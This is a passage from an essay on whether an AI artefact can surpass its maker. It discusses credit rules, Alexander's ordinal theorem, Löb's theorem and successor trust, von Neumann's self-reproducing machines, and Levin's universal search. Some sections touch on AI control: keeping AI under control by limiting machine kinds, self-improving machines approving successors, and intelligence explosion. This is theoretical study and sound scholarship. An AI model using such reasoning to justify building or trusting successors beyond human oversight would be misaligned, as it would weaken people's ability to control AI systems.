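The ceiling claim is therefore true by definition if the maker can use the artefact's help, and is a substantive question only if neither gets help. The numbered argument confuses these two cases. Its fourth step counts everything the artefact solves as part of the maker's range, which is right for the aided range of 190. Its last step then treats that range as a measure of the maker's own intelligence, which is more naturally measured by the unaided range of 100.

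### What a maker could come to solve

Someone might say that the maker could solve all 190 problems from the start, because it could solve them by building the artefact. If the artefact could build a device that solves 300 problems, the maker could already solve those too, by building the artefact that builds the device. On this view, nothing descended from the maker could ever solve more problems than the maker.

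This stretches "can" too far. A newborn baby could come to speak Portuguese, but it cannot speak Portuguese yet. The reading also ignores the limits that are part of the definition of a range. If the limit is an hour per problem, a maker who needs five years to build the artefact cannot use it to solve anything within the limit. If the limit is five years, the maker can, but then the artefact must also get five years. Its five years begin where the maker's ended, so it might learn or build enough to solve problems the maker could not have solved within the limit. The maker can be credited in advance with everything the artefact can solve only if there is no time limit, as in Deutsch's claim that people and thinking machines have the same range.

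A more useful way to account for what a system could come to do is to measure how fast its abilities grow. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes *S*(*t*) for what a system can solve at time *t* and *S*′(*t*) for how fast that is growing. Wang thinks the growth rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence, and calls the current level "skill" or "expertise". A calculator has some skill but a growth rate of zero, because the same input always produces the same output.

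Suppose the maker took three years to build the artefact. If we count problems solved with it, the maker's range grew from 100 to 190, or by 30 problems a year. An artefact that never learns stays at 150. On Wang's view, the maker could therefore be more intelligent than the artefact while solving fewer problems unaided. But an artefact that learns might improve by more than 30 problems a year, so this comparison could also go either way.

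### Ranking by inclusion

If we compare totals, the artefact exceeds its maker, because it solves 90 problems the maker cannot and fails on only 40 that the maker can solve. Under a stricter rule, one system exceeds another only if it solves everything the other solves and at least one more problem. By that rule neither exceeds the other, because each solves problems the other cannot.

Wang regards comparison as more fundamental than measurement, partly because we may be able to rank some pairs of systems but not others. He expects this to be true even of versions of his own AI system, NARS, since one version may do better in one environment and another elsewhere.

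Inclusion is very demanding. A machine that could settle every open question in mathematics and medicine would not exceed its maker if the maker could tie a shoelace and the machine couldn't. This rule makes the ceiling easy to defend, but a defender who adopts it gives up most of the claim. The numbered argument was supposed to show that the maker solves everything the artefact solves. In the example the maker doesn't, so the defender can conclude only that neither exceeds the other, which is much weaker.

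Inclusion is less demanding when limited to one kind of problem. A calculator solves every multiplication its builder can and many more, so it exceeds its builder at multiplication even though it cannot tie shoelaces.

Now suppose engineers improve the artefact until it also solves the 40 problems it used to miss. It then solves all 190 unaided and exceeds the maker both by count and by inclusion. If only the maker gets help, though, the maker also scores 190 and is still not behind. The maker used to add 40 problems to what the artefact could solve alone, but now adds none. Checking only whether the maker with the artefact is behind the artefact alone would therefore miss the point at which the maker becomes unnecessary.

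### Following maker's credit upward

Maker's credit could still preserve the ceiling even if the artefact no longer helps its maker. Under that rule, the maker still scores 190 after selling the artefact. We can test the rule by applying it to makers that something else made.

If making a solver counts as solving, a maker gets credit for every problem its creation solves, so no creation can solve more problems than its maker. A teacher who trains a mathematician would get credit for the theorems the student proves, and so would the teacher's own teachers and the student's parents. Evolution produced all of these people, so it would get credit for every problem that anyone has ever solved.

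The rule also implies that ranges can never grow from one generation to the next, because each maker's range includes the range of whatever it makes. Einstein's single-celled ancestors would therefore have been able to solve at least as many problems as Einstein, and on the range view they would have been at least as intelligent.

A student differs from a device in that a teacher changes somebody who already exists. But students and machines that learn both do much of the work themselves. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became strong by playing millions of games against itself. If the student's own efforts mean that the teacher has not proved the theorem, it is hard to see why the designers should get credit for the strength the program gained from its games.

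Letting credit pass only one step, from a system to its direct maker, does not help either. An engineer who built calculators by hand would then get credit for the sums the calculators do, but an engineer who built a robot to assemble identical calculators would get none.

A better reply is that makers deserve only part of the credit, which is how most people talk about teachers. If each step back halves the credit, someone ten steps back gets less than a thousandth of it, so the single-celled ancestors are no longer a problem. But partial credit doesn't support the ceiling. In the example, half credit for the 90 problems that only the artefact can solve gives the maker 100 + 45 = 145, which is still less than the artefact's 150. The maker would need more than five ninths of the credit to get ahead. One could also subtract the maker's 45 from the artefact's total, leaving it with 105, but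 that would be dividing up a reward rather than measuring what each of them can do.

### Conditions on the credit

Another way to stop the regress is to keep full credit but attach a condition to it. However, the argument for the ceiling requires the maker to get credit for every problem the artefact can solve. If the condition excludes even one of those problems that the maker cannot solve unaided, the maker's range no longer includes all of the artefact's.

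*Intention.* Perhaps makers get credit only for problems they meant the device to solve. This excludes most parents, and it excludes evolution, which has no intentions. Two projects at Anthropic in August 2026 show what else it excludes. In one, Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, but its attempt led to a different new result, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied Claude's work to understand the result. In the other, a team had Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, building on earlier work. The agents finished in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

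Intending a result is a poor measure of having contributed to it. If intention determined credit, people at Anthropic would get full credit for the Fermat project and none for the byproduct, although they seem to have supplied very little of the mathematics in either case. Similarly, a king who orders a bridge intends to have one, but the engineers work out how to keep it up.

It is also unclear how specific the intention must be. If the builder of a calculator must have had each multiplication result in mind to get credit for it, the builder gets almost no credit. If a general intention to build something that multiplies is enough, the same rule applies to the developer of a general-purpose AI model, who intends it to solve whatever anyone asks. The developer then gets credit for nearly everything the model solves, which is almost the same as giving makers credit without any condition.

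Suppose instead that makers get credit only for answers they foresaw. The programmers of Block's look-up table would keep their credit, because they approved every reply in advance. But someone who has foreseen an answer has already found it, so this version adds nothing to what the maker can solve unaided, and the maker in the example stays at 100.

A weaker version requires the maker to foresee only that the device will get the answer right. The calculator's builder can foresee that without knowing any of the products. The developers of a research model usually can't, because nobody knows which open problems it will solve until it has tried them. Under the weaker version, then, makers get credit when their machines reliably carry out a known method, but not for the discoveries that make people wonder whether a machine has surpassed its maker.

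Requiring the maker to *understand how the device works* excludes evolution again, and parents too, since nobody needs to understand a brain to have a child. The calculator's builder and the programmers of Deep Blue still qualify. The requirement mostly excludes the developers of today's AI models, who know how they trained a model but often can't explain how it reached a particular answer.

A person can understand a device without being able to do what it does. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched for moves, but without it, any of them would have lost easily to Kasparov. A technician who repairs calculators may understand them as well as the builder does. If understanding a device is enough to get credit for the problems it solves, the technician should get that credit too, and the rule no longer applies only to makers.

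### Understanding the answer

Some people also require that humans understand the solution to a mathematical problem before it counts as solved. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and intelligible, and must give people insight. The new proof does not yet meet this standard. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

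This demand could preserve the ceiling by lowering the artefact's score instead of raising the maker's. Suppose people understand the artefact's solutions to the 60 shared problems but to only 30 of the other 90. If the rest don't count, its score is 90, below the maker's 100.

Suppose a machine produces a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can follow yet. It makes more sense to say that the machine has established that the hypothesis is true, and that explaining why to people is a separate problem, than to count the proof only once somebody follows it. Otherwise the machine's range would grow whenever somebody managed to follow another of its proofs, even if the machine hadn't been used for a year. De Toffoli and Duede may well be right that mathematicians care more about the explanation, but the machine's makers haven't produced one either, so this gives them no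 advantage over it.

The body that offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis also distinguishes correctness from understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomes the news that Alpöge's proof has passed formal verification, and expects an arduous journey from there to "rigorous human understanding". Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, at least two years must pass after publication before the institute will even consider a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, told reporters that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

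The institute has to decide who gets the money. It doesn't have to decide who can solve more problems, and we can't infer that from how it awards the money. As McBurnett notes, Alpöge himself wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that would still be true if he received the whole prize.

### When the maker is thousands of people

The example so far has had a single maker, but modern AI systems have many. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the solution under the direction of the company's mathematicians. One could credit those mathematicians, the engineers who built the model, or the many people who wrote the text it learned from.

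That last group caused an argument. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working toward a similar breakthrough, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* raises the question of whether OpenAI's models could have used their data. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI would not say whether the model's training involved user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts. If the training did include those prompts, the two would have a claim to some credit for a system they had no part in designing.

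If each contributor received full credit as a maker, everyone who had ever posted a useful piece of mathematics online, and so helped to train the model, would count as having solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That would be absurd, so the credit must go to the contributors as a group. McBurnett compares the new mathematics to ATLAS, a particle physics collaboration whose papers have thousands of authors. Being listed as an author on such a paper doesn't imply that a person could have run the experiment alone.

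If the maker is a group, we have to compare the artefact with the group, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the maker in the example is one engineer on a team. The artefact can solve 90 problems that the engineer can't, and the engineer's colleagues can solve 80 of those. They can also solve 30 problems that neither the engineer nor the artefact can. The team can then solve 100 + 80 + 30 = 210 problems, and the artefact can solve 150. So the artefact solves more problems than the engineer but fewer than the team, though it still solves ten that nobody on the team can.

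Adding people to a group can only increase what it can solve, so a large enough group may overtake almost any artefact. Chollet and Chiang have in mind the largest group, civilization. It is legitimate to compare a machine with either one person or a group, depending on the question. A company that wants to know whether a machine could replace an engineer should compare it with one engineer, but finding out whether anyone at all could do without the machine requires comparing it with everyone.

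In a way, the group also includes earlier generations, since engineers rely on the algebra, electricity and programming languages they developed. But an AI model has learned from the same inherited knowledge. A fair comparison lets both the engineer and the model use that knowledge, but doesn't let either use the other. Allowing only the engineer to use it would again help just one side.

Artefacts can also work in groups, as the 10,000 agents did, so perhaps a team of engineers should be compared with a team of copies. Copies of one program start with the same abilities, so another copy may add less to the range of problems the group can solve than a person with different training would. But if a problem divides into thousands of parts, the copies can work on them all at once and may finish within a time limit that one copy could not meet.

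## Whether a maker that understands its creation must know more than it

These comparisons don't rule out an artefact that solves more problems than its maker when both work alone. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls it a paradox that machines might be more intelligent than the people who created them. A theorem by the mathematician Samuel Alexander seems to show that this can't happen, at least for makers of a certain kind, and it doesn't rely on tool credit or maker's credit.

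The theorem is about makers that know their creation's code and know that the creation is truthful. The proof is short, but Alexander measures mathematical knowledge with an unfamiliar kind of number.

### Numbers that continue past the infinite

*Ordinals* begin with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after all of these and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The next ordinal after all of those is ω·2, and ω·3, ω² and far larger ordinals come later.

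No one can count down through the ordinals forever. Every ordinal smaller than ω is a whole number, so the first step down from ω must land on one. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. A larger number allows a longer descent, but it still ends. Fractions can keep getting smaller forever, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. In an endless line of machines, each could therefore have a lower universal intelligence than the one before, but this would be impossible if the scores were ordinals.

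Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, represents ordinals by computer programs called *notations*. A program is a notation if everything it prints is also a notation. The definition starts from the program "End", which is a notation because it stops without printing anything. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal larger than those of all the programs it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
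|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | End | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | Print('End') | 2 |
| an endless loop | all three programs above, then the next in the series, and so on forever | ω |
| a program that prints the loop | the loop | ω + 1 |

The loop needs only a few lines of code. It starts with the text "End" and prints it. Then it puts "Print('" in front and "')" behind, prints the result, and repeats these two steps forever.

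A program that prints "Hello" is not a notation, because "Hello" isn't one. A program that prints its own code isn't a notation either. If it were, it would have to stand for an ordinal larger than itself. The full definition excludes it by admitting only the programs that the rule requires, starting from "End".

### Measuring intelligence by ordinals

In this theory, a machine knows a fact if it would list that fact when ordered to spend eternity listing everything it knew. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose notation it knows to be a notation. A machine that recognized only the first three programs in the table would score 3. One that recognized every program in the series but not the loop would score ω.

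Alexander argues that naming ever larger ordinals tests intelligence because it requires pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalize. Anyone who has reached ω can get to ω + 1 and ω + 2 by adding another "Print" each time, but would never reach ω·2 that way. That takes a second loop that starts where the first one left off. Reaching ω² takes a program that writes such loops, and going much further takes another new idea.

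Alexander compares the ordinals to a ladder. On a good ladder for comparing climbers, each climber has some rung they cannot reach, and the ordinals meet this condition. No program can print all the ordinal notations and nothing else, because it would then be a notation itself. It would have to print itself, and so stand for an ordinal larger than the one it stands for, which is impossible.

### The proof

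Call the maker X and its creation Y. Both are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true.

1. Imagine ordering Y to spend eternity listing every notation it knows.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints the same list. X writes a general simulator of a machine obeying this order and pastes Y's code into it.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
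4. A program that prints only notations is a notation. So X knows that P is one.
5. P stands for the smallest ordinal larger than everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's score. X's score must be larger than every notation X knows, including P. So X scores higher than Y.

For example, if Y recognizes every program in the series but not the loop, Y scores ω. P then stands for ω, and X scores at least ω + 1. X never has to run P, so it doesn't matter if Y is far too fast or complicated for X to simulate.

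A maker can't get around the theorem by choosing the design at random. If X picks Y at random from ten designs and knows that the result will be truthful, then X must know that all ten designs are truthful, so it ranks higher than every one of them. The theorem also applies to a machine that rewrites itself. If the machine knows in advance its new version's code and that the new version will be truthful, the new version ranks lower than the old one.

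### Why no line of lone makers can go on forever

Suppose Y makes a third machine, which makes a fourth, and so on, with each maker knowing the next machine's code and knowing that it is truthful. The scores fall at every step, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the line of machines must end.

Alexander named this result after the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which holds that any endless line of organisms must include at least one with two parents. Even plants that normally fertilize themselves occasionally cross with others, for instance when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen.

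People who reject the measure of intelligence still have to accept that such a line must end, because that statement doesn't mention intelligence. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* presents it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But the limit is weak, because the line can still be extremely long. If the first maker scores ω or more, the limit doesn't rule out a billion generations, and an explosion might need only ten. The fact that each machine ranks below its maker is stronger evidence, but how much it matters depends on whether the measure captures what we care about.

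Alexander points out that Y may be faster than X and do better in situations that require quick decisions. For a long time, Y's descendants might seem better at solving problems even as their mathematical knowledge shrank. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra grows new heads as the player cuts them off, but always eventually dies if the player keeps cutting.

The theorem therefore doesn't support the ceiling claim if range means the problems a system can solve under stated limits. X could outrank Y and still solve fewer problems in an hour, a year or a century.

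### Two makers who keep secrets

The theorem also has a loophole for makers who collaborate. Suppose X writes half of Y's code and hides it from a second machine, which writes the other half and hides it from X. If the two makers trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither has the complete code it would need to write P, so Y may outrank them both.

Even with this loophole, Y would still rank below a single machine that had made both collaborators and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs. Alexander speculates that machines may need to collaborate to keep producing new ones, so people who wanted to keep AI under control could limit how many different kinds they create.

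If the collaborators later exchange their halves of the code, each then knows all of Y's code and that Y is truthful, and so outranks Y. This is odd, because Y is as capable as before and the makers have only read a file. The measure counts whatever makers can infer from their creation as part of their knowledge, so it compares the maker's aided knowledge with the artefact's unaided knowledge.

Learning raises a similar problem. A maker may know a new machine's code, but not what the machine will later learn from the world. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* argues that the machine will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, so we could tell the maker what they were. The paper also allows a machine to learn that something is an ordinal from a mathematics professor it trusts. If the machine Y meets such a professor and its maker X doesn't,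 Y may become more intelligent than X. Telling X what the professor said would restore X's lead, but only by giving X knowledge that Y acquired.

### The other assumptions

Alexander assumes that a machine knows everything that follows from what it knows. Turing had warned against this assumption when he discussed whether machines can surprise us. If it were true, any machine that knew the axioms of Lean would know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, because the new proof derives it from those axioms. A machine also could never surpass its maker by working out the consequences of what the maker already knew, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed its designers this way.

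A defender could correctly reply that the proof needs only a few simple deductions, so an ordinary person who knew Y's code and knew that Y was truthful could also write P and conclude that it was a notation. But this makes the measure look worse, because the person would outrank Y without independently recognizing any of the large notations on Y's list or knowing how large P's ordinal was. A child could similarly win a contest to name the bigger number by adding one to whatever the opponent says.

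For a stronger example, suppose a machine accepts a program as a notation only after finding a proof that Lean has verified. Anyone who knows that Lean's proofs are reliable can write a program that lists every program Lean could prove to be a notation. That program stands for an ordinal larger than any the machine can name. So the person ranks above the machine, however good the machine is at mathematics, and doesn't need to know its code.

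The proof also depends on perfect truthfulness. If Y lists even one program that is not a notation, P isn't a notation either, and the argument fails. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* notes that a real machine might announce that 1 = 0 out of spite, or say nothing at all, and that the theory offers little insight into such machines. A machine that made one mistake in a million statements could still know far more mathematics than its maker.

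Pei Wang objected to treating an intelligent system as no more than a set of mathematical facts. Alexander accepts the objection, but considers mathematical knowledge an important part of intelligence, and suggests "mathematical-knowledge-level" as a better name for the measure used in the theorem. Even within mathematics, machine X could score higher than machine Y while each knew theorems that the other did not.

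The later paper *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) explores measures closer to performance. Agents compete at predicting sequences, and an agent's intelligence depends on which competitors it can defeat. The competitors are ranked by how quickly their running times grow. On a measure like this, an agent can't get the same score as a machine that predicts well just by being able to describe that machine.

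### Why a machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness

If a machine knew its own code and knew that it was truthful, the proof would apply to it as both maker and creation, and it would have to score higher than itself. So no machine of this idealized kind can know both. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved this in a different way in 1985.

A truthful machine can know its own code or its own truthfulness without knowing the other. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs a truthful machine that knows its exact code but not that it is truthful. Timothy Carlson had proved that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. According to *On Controllability of AI*, a theorem by Charlesworth extends the difficulty to people who may make mistakes, so that no human or machine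 can pass a rigorous, deductive test of comprehending itself.

This limit explains how a machine can copy itself without violating Alexander's theorem, even though the copy has the same score as the original. The theorem requires a lower score only if the original knows that the copy is truthful, and it can't know this, because it would then know the same about itself. A maker without this knowledge can therefore produce its equal, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from producing its superior.

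### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff encountered the related problem of how a machine could justify approving its successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announces their work, describes machines that approve the construction of very similar machines with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

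Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, explains the problem with a machine that may take some action only after proving a particular statement. Suppose it may open a valve only after proving that opening it is safe. It builds an assistant to look for a proof, using the same axioms and rules as the machine, and the assistant reports that it has found one.

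The machine still can't open the valve, because it knows that "opening the valve is safe" is provable but cannot conclude that the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can prove that a statement is true if it is provable only when the system can already prove the statement itself. So the machine has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows in advance that every line will be correct.

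Letting the machine act whenever it can prove that a proof exists solves the assistant's case, but Weaver shows that it doesn't solve others. For example, the machine can prove that, for each whole number, it could prove that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. It cannot conclude from this that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids.

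Another remedy is to give the assistant weaker axioms, which the machine can prove reliable. But the assistant would have to give its own assistant even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the last, much like the decline in Alexander's line of makers.

Weaver's own solution adds the concept of an *assertible* statement, one that somebody has a perfect justification for asserting. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it avoids contradiction by not assuming that assertible statements are true in general. The proof gives the machine a principled reason to act on the assistant's report, but someone has to decide beforehand that assertibility is enough to justify opening the valve.

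The difficulty also arises outside machines that prove theorems in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two replacements.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other even if it could. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem is no obstacle to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They also want an agent to be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict, as it would have to if the successor were better at choosing.

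Their results depend on strong assumptions, such as that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. They describe one theorem as "still not very satisfying", because it practically assumes that the agent already believes its own decisions are good. Using probabilities removes the logical obstacle, but the agent still needs a reason to assign its successor a high probability of being right.

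### Whether the builders of today's AI meet the conditions

The people who train AI models easily meet one of Alexander's conditions. They have the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and the program that runs them. They could paste both into a simulator without understanding how the model works, and that is all the proof requires them to do with the code. So the theorem isn't really about makers who understand their creations in the ordinary sense.

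Builders do not meet the other condition, because they can't know that their models are truthful. Today's language models sometimes assert false things. Even if a future model never made a mistake, its builders would have to know that it would make none about infinitely many mathematical statements, and they can test only finitely many.

People disagree about whether we can get mathematical knowledge from a neural network at all. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that a program's output can give us the kind of knowledge that a proof does if the program mechanizes something like ordinary human mathematical reasoning. Outside special cases, a neural network's report cannot do this directly. A good track record may still be an excellent reason to believe the network's next answer, just as the professor's reputation is a reason to believe the professor, but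 it is a much weaker reason to believe that every answer the network could give is true.

Developers of self-improving AI have mostly given up trying to prove that each new version is better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *Gödel machine*, which rewrites part of its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report that practical systems rely on statistical estimates and tests instead. One of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own software and records how the new versions perform on programming tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also find no evidence that current language models have complete access to their own workings.

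Passing a test doesn't establish truthfulness in Alexander's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to machines that developers accept because of test results. A maker can build only machines that rank below it if it knows all of their code and insists on knowing that they will never assert anything false. Relying on good test results instead may allow it to build a machine that ranks above it, but it then has to accept some risk that the machine is wrong.

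## Whether a simple maker can build something of greater range

In Alexander's theorem, the maker ranks higher because it knows its creation's code. Building anything seems to take knowledge of this kind. John von Neumann observed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966, edited by Arthur Burks) that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus rules for turning the description into a machine. The builder would then contain everything its product contains and more, so each generation would be simpler than the last.

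John von Neumann observed that a machine seems to have to be more complicated than anything it builds, yet today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones. He remarked that each of these thoughts seems obvious after a minute, although they contradict each other. By "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", which is close to range.

A single gene is also much simpler than the body it helps to build. Von Neumann found this less puzzling than evolution, because a gene acts inside a living organism and may only have to supply a few cues. Evolution started from simple things in lifeless surroundings.

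### A machine that copies itself

To resolve the contradiction, he imagined a machine floating in a container full of spare parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, such as girders, muscles that contract, switches, and devices that join or cut other parts. He warned against using whole organisms as parts, which would leave nothing to explain, or atoms, which would bog the designer down in chemistry.

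The machine has three components and a description, which is a chain of girders that spells out instructions in binary code:

- The *constructor* (A) reads a description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description.
- The *copier* (B) turns one description into two without interpreting it.
- The *controller* (C) tells the other two when to act. It has B copy the description, has A build a machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine and cuts both loose.

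If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the machine produces another like itself, complete with a description. None of the three components can do this alone. (The parent has no description left at the end, but it would if B made three copies.)

The copier prevents an endless regress. Without it, a description would have to include a full description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. An English instruction can reproduce itself in the same way: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who obeys it writes the same instruction again. The quoted words don't have to describe themselves, because the writer copies them.

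Cells also use their genes in these two ways, reading them to build proteins and copying them for the next generation. Binghamton University's lecture notes *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically Inspired Computing* (2024) point out that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

So far, the machine has only built machines equal to itself. Now suppose the description also covers a fourth component, D, such as a calculator. The parent, made of A, B and C, then builds a child made of A, B, C and D, which can multiply numbers even though the parent can't.

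This refutes the idea that a product must be simpler than its builder, but the plan for the calculator had to come from somewhere. Von Neumann conceded in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk he gave the year before, that a machine can build something larger and more complex only if it receives instructions that are presumably larger still. If an engineer wrote the plan, it is natural to call the engineer the real maker, and the question is again whether the engineer could make something better than an engineer.

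Random changes in the description could let later machines solve more problems than their ancestors. A change in the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce, but a change in the part that describes D produces a child with a slightly different calculator, which it passes on. Nobody has to design the new calculator. It will probably be worse than the old one, and, as Ashby's critics at the Macy conference pointed out, randomness alone supplies no knowledge of arithmetic. But if machines with better calculators leave more offspring, the improvements can accumulate.

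### The threshold and its critics

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complication can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build ones as complicated as themselves or more so. He thought this growth could become "explosive". He guessed that the critical number of parts was "in the millions", but said he had no good estimate and that the number would depend on the choice of starting parts.

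A large number of parts is clearly not enough, since a heap of gravel has many parts and builds nothing. The parts also have to form something like a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. If the parts are sophisticated, few are needed. The instruction above needs only one sentence because the person who obeys it does all the difficult work. The number of parts therefore reflects how sophisticated they are at least as much as what a maker needs.

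Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, argued in 2000 that von Neumann was trying to explain how machines could become more complicated over time, not just how they could reproduce, as many readers had assumed. Much simpler means would have been enough for self-copying alone. The Binghamton University notes give the same reading, and add that von Neumann considered mere self-copying trivial because growing crystals do it. On this reading, his achievement was to describe a huge family of self-copying machines, some far more complicated than others, in which small changes to a machine's description lead from one to the next. This shows that small changes can lead from simpler machines to more complicated ones, but not that random changes are likely to do so. Computer versions of his machine have been so brittle that most changes break them.

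In *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008), Menezes and Kabamba complain that von Neumann defined neither complexity nor degeneration and never calculated his threshold. They rely on the theory in *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008), which replaces complexity with *generation rank*. A machine that can't build any other machine has rank 0. One that can build machines of rank 0, but nothing higher, has rank 1, and so on. Machines that can start an endless line of descendants have the highest rank.

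Suppose, for example, that the only machines in the world are these:

| Machine | What it can build | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| drill | no machines | 0 |
| robot | drills | 1 |
| factory | robots | 2 |
| self-copier | itself | 3 |

The theorem is that every machine below the threshold, here 3, can build only machines of lower rank than its own, while a machine at the threshold can avoid this decline. The proof uses the definition of rank, by which a robot that could build something of rank 1 would have rank 2.

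This is a precise version of von Neumann's claim, but it concerns how many generations can follow a machine, not how many problems the machine can solve. A chess computer that beats every human player has rank 0 if it doesn't build anything, which is lower than the rank of a bacterium. An engineer who builds the chess computer has made something of lower rank that is much better at chess. Like Alexander's theorem about ordinals, this theorem doesn't rule out building something of greater range.

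### Searching through every program

Von Neumann's machine has to assemble physical parts, but a maker that produces a program can be much simpler, at least if time is unlimited. In a two-page paper published in Russian in 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin sketched a single program that solves any problem whose answers another program can check, provided an answer exists and some program can find it.

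*Universal search*, as people now call it, runs all possible programs at once and checks whatever they print. It stops as soon as an answer passes. The programs don't get equal time. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. (There are more programs of each greater length, so their shares could add up to more than the whole. To prevent this, Levin's scheme needs a code in which no program is the beginning of another.)

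Suppose some program of *l* bits would find and check an answer in *t* steps. Universal search gives that program one step in every 2^l^, so it finds an answer within about 2^l^ × *t* steps. The table shows how long universal search would take to match a program that needs 1,000 steps, on a computer that does a billion steps a second, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs.

| Length of the program | Steps needed | Time |
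|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 bits | about 1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 10^18^ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^33^ | 40 million billion years |

A hundred bits is only about twelve typed characters, and most useful programs are far longer.

For any particular rival, though, 2^l^ is a fixed number, however large the problems become. Trevisan (2010) states in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than any other fixed algorithm. So if P equals NP, we already have a program that finds answers reasonably quickly whenever they are quick to check, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Smith remarks that Levin wrote this program down decades ago, though people who suspect P equals NP tend to imagine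 a clever algorithm that nobody has been smart enough to think of.

A real example came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published separate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same week. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time of roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. The algorithm counts a formula's solutions, so a program can find one by fixing one variable at a time and counting again. Levin's search had therefore been solving every satisfiable 3-SAT formula in less than exponential time since 1973, although nobody could have known this. If the new algorithm takes 10,000 bits to write down, Levin's search is slower by a factor of up to 2^10,000^, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

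The new algorithm has the same weakness. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula has to be before the algorithm does more than try every possibility. For the faster of its two versions, the formula must have at least 2^131,071^ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Smith's solver

Levin's search needs a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Warren Smith extended the idea to his own intelligence tests, which score answers instead of just passing or failing them. His solver works through the list of all possible programs, adding one to its collection each time it receives a new problem. It runs the programs in its collection on earlier problems to see how well they would have scored, then uses the best one to answer the new problem.

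Some programs never stop, so each one on the list begins by calculating a limit on its own running time from the length of its input, and stops when it reaches that limit. The solver at first spends half its time using the current best program and half searching for a better one. It then gradually reduces the share it spends searching to almost zero.

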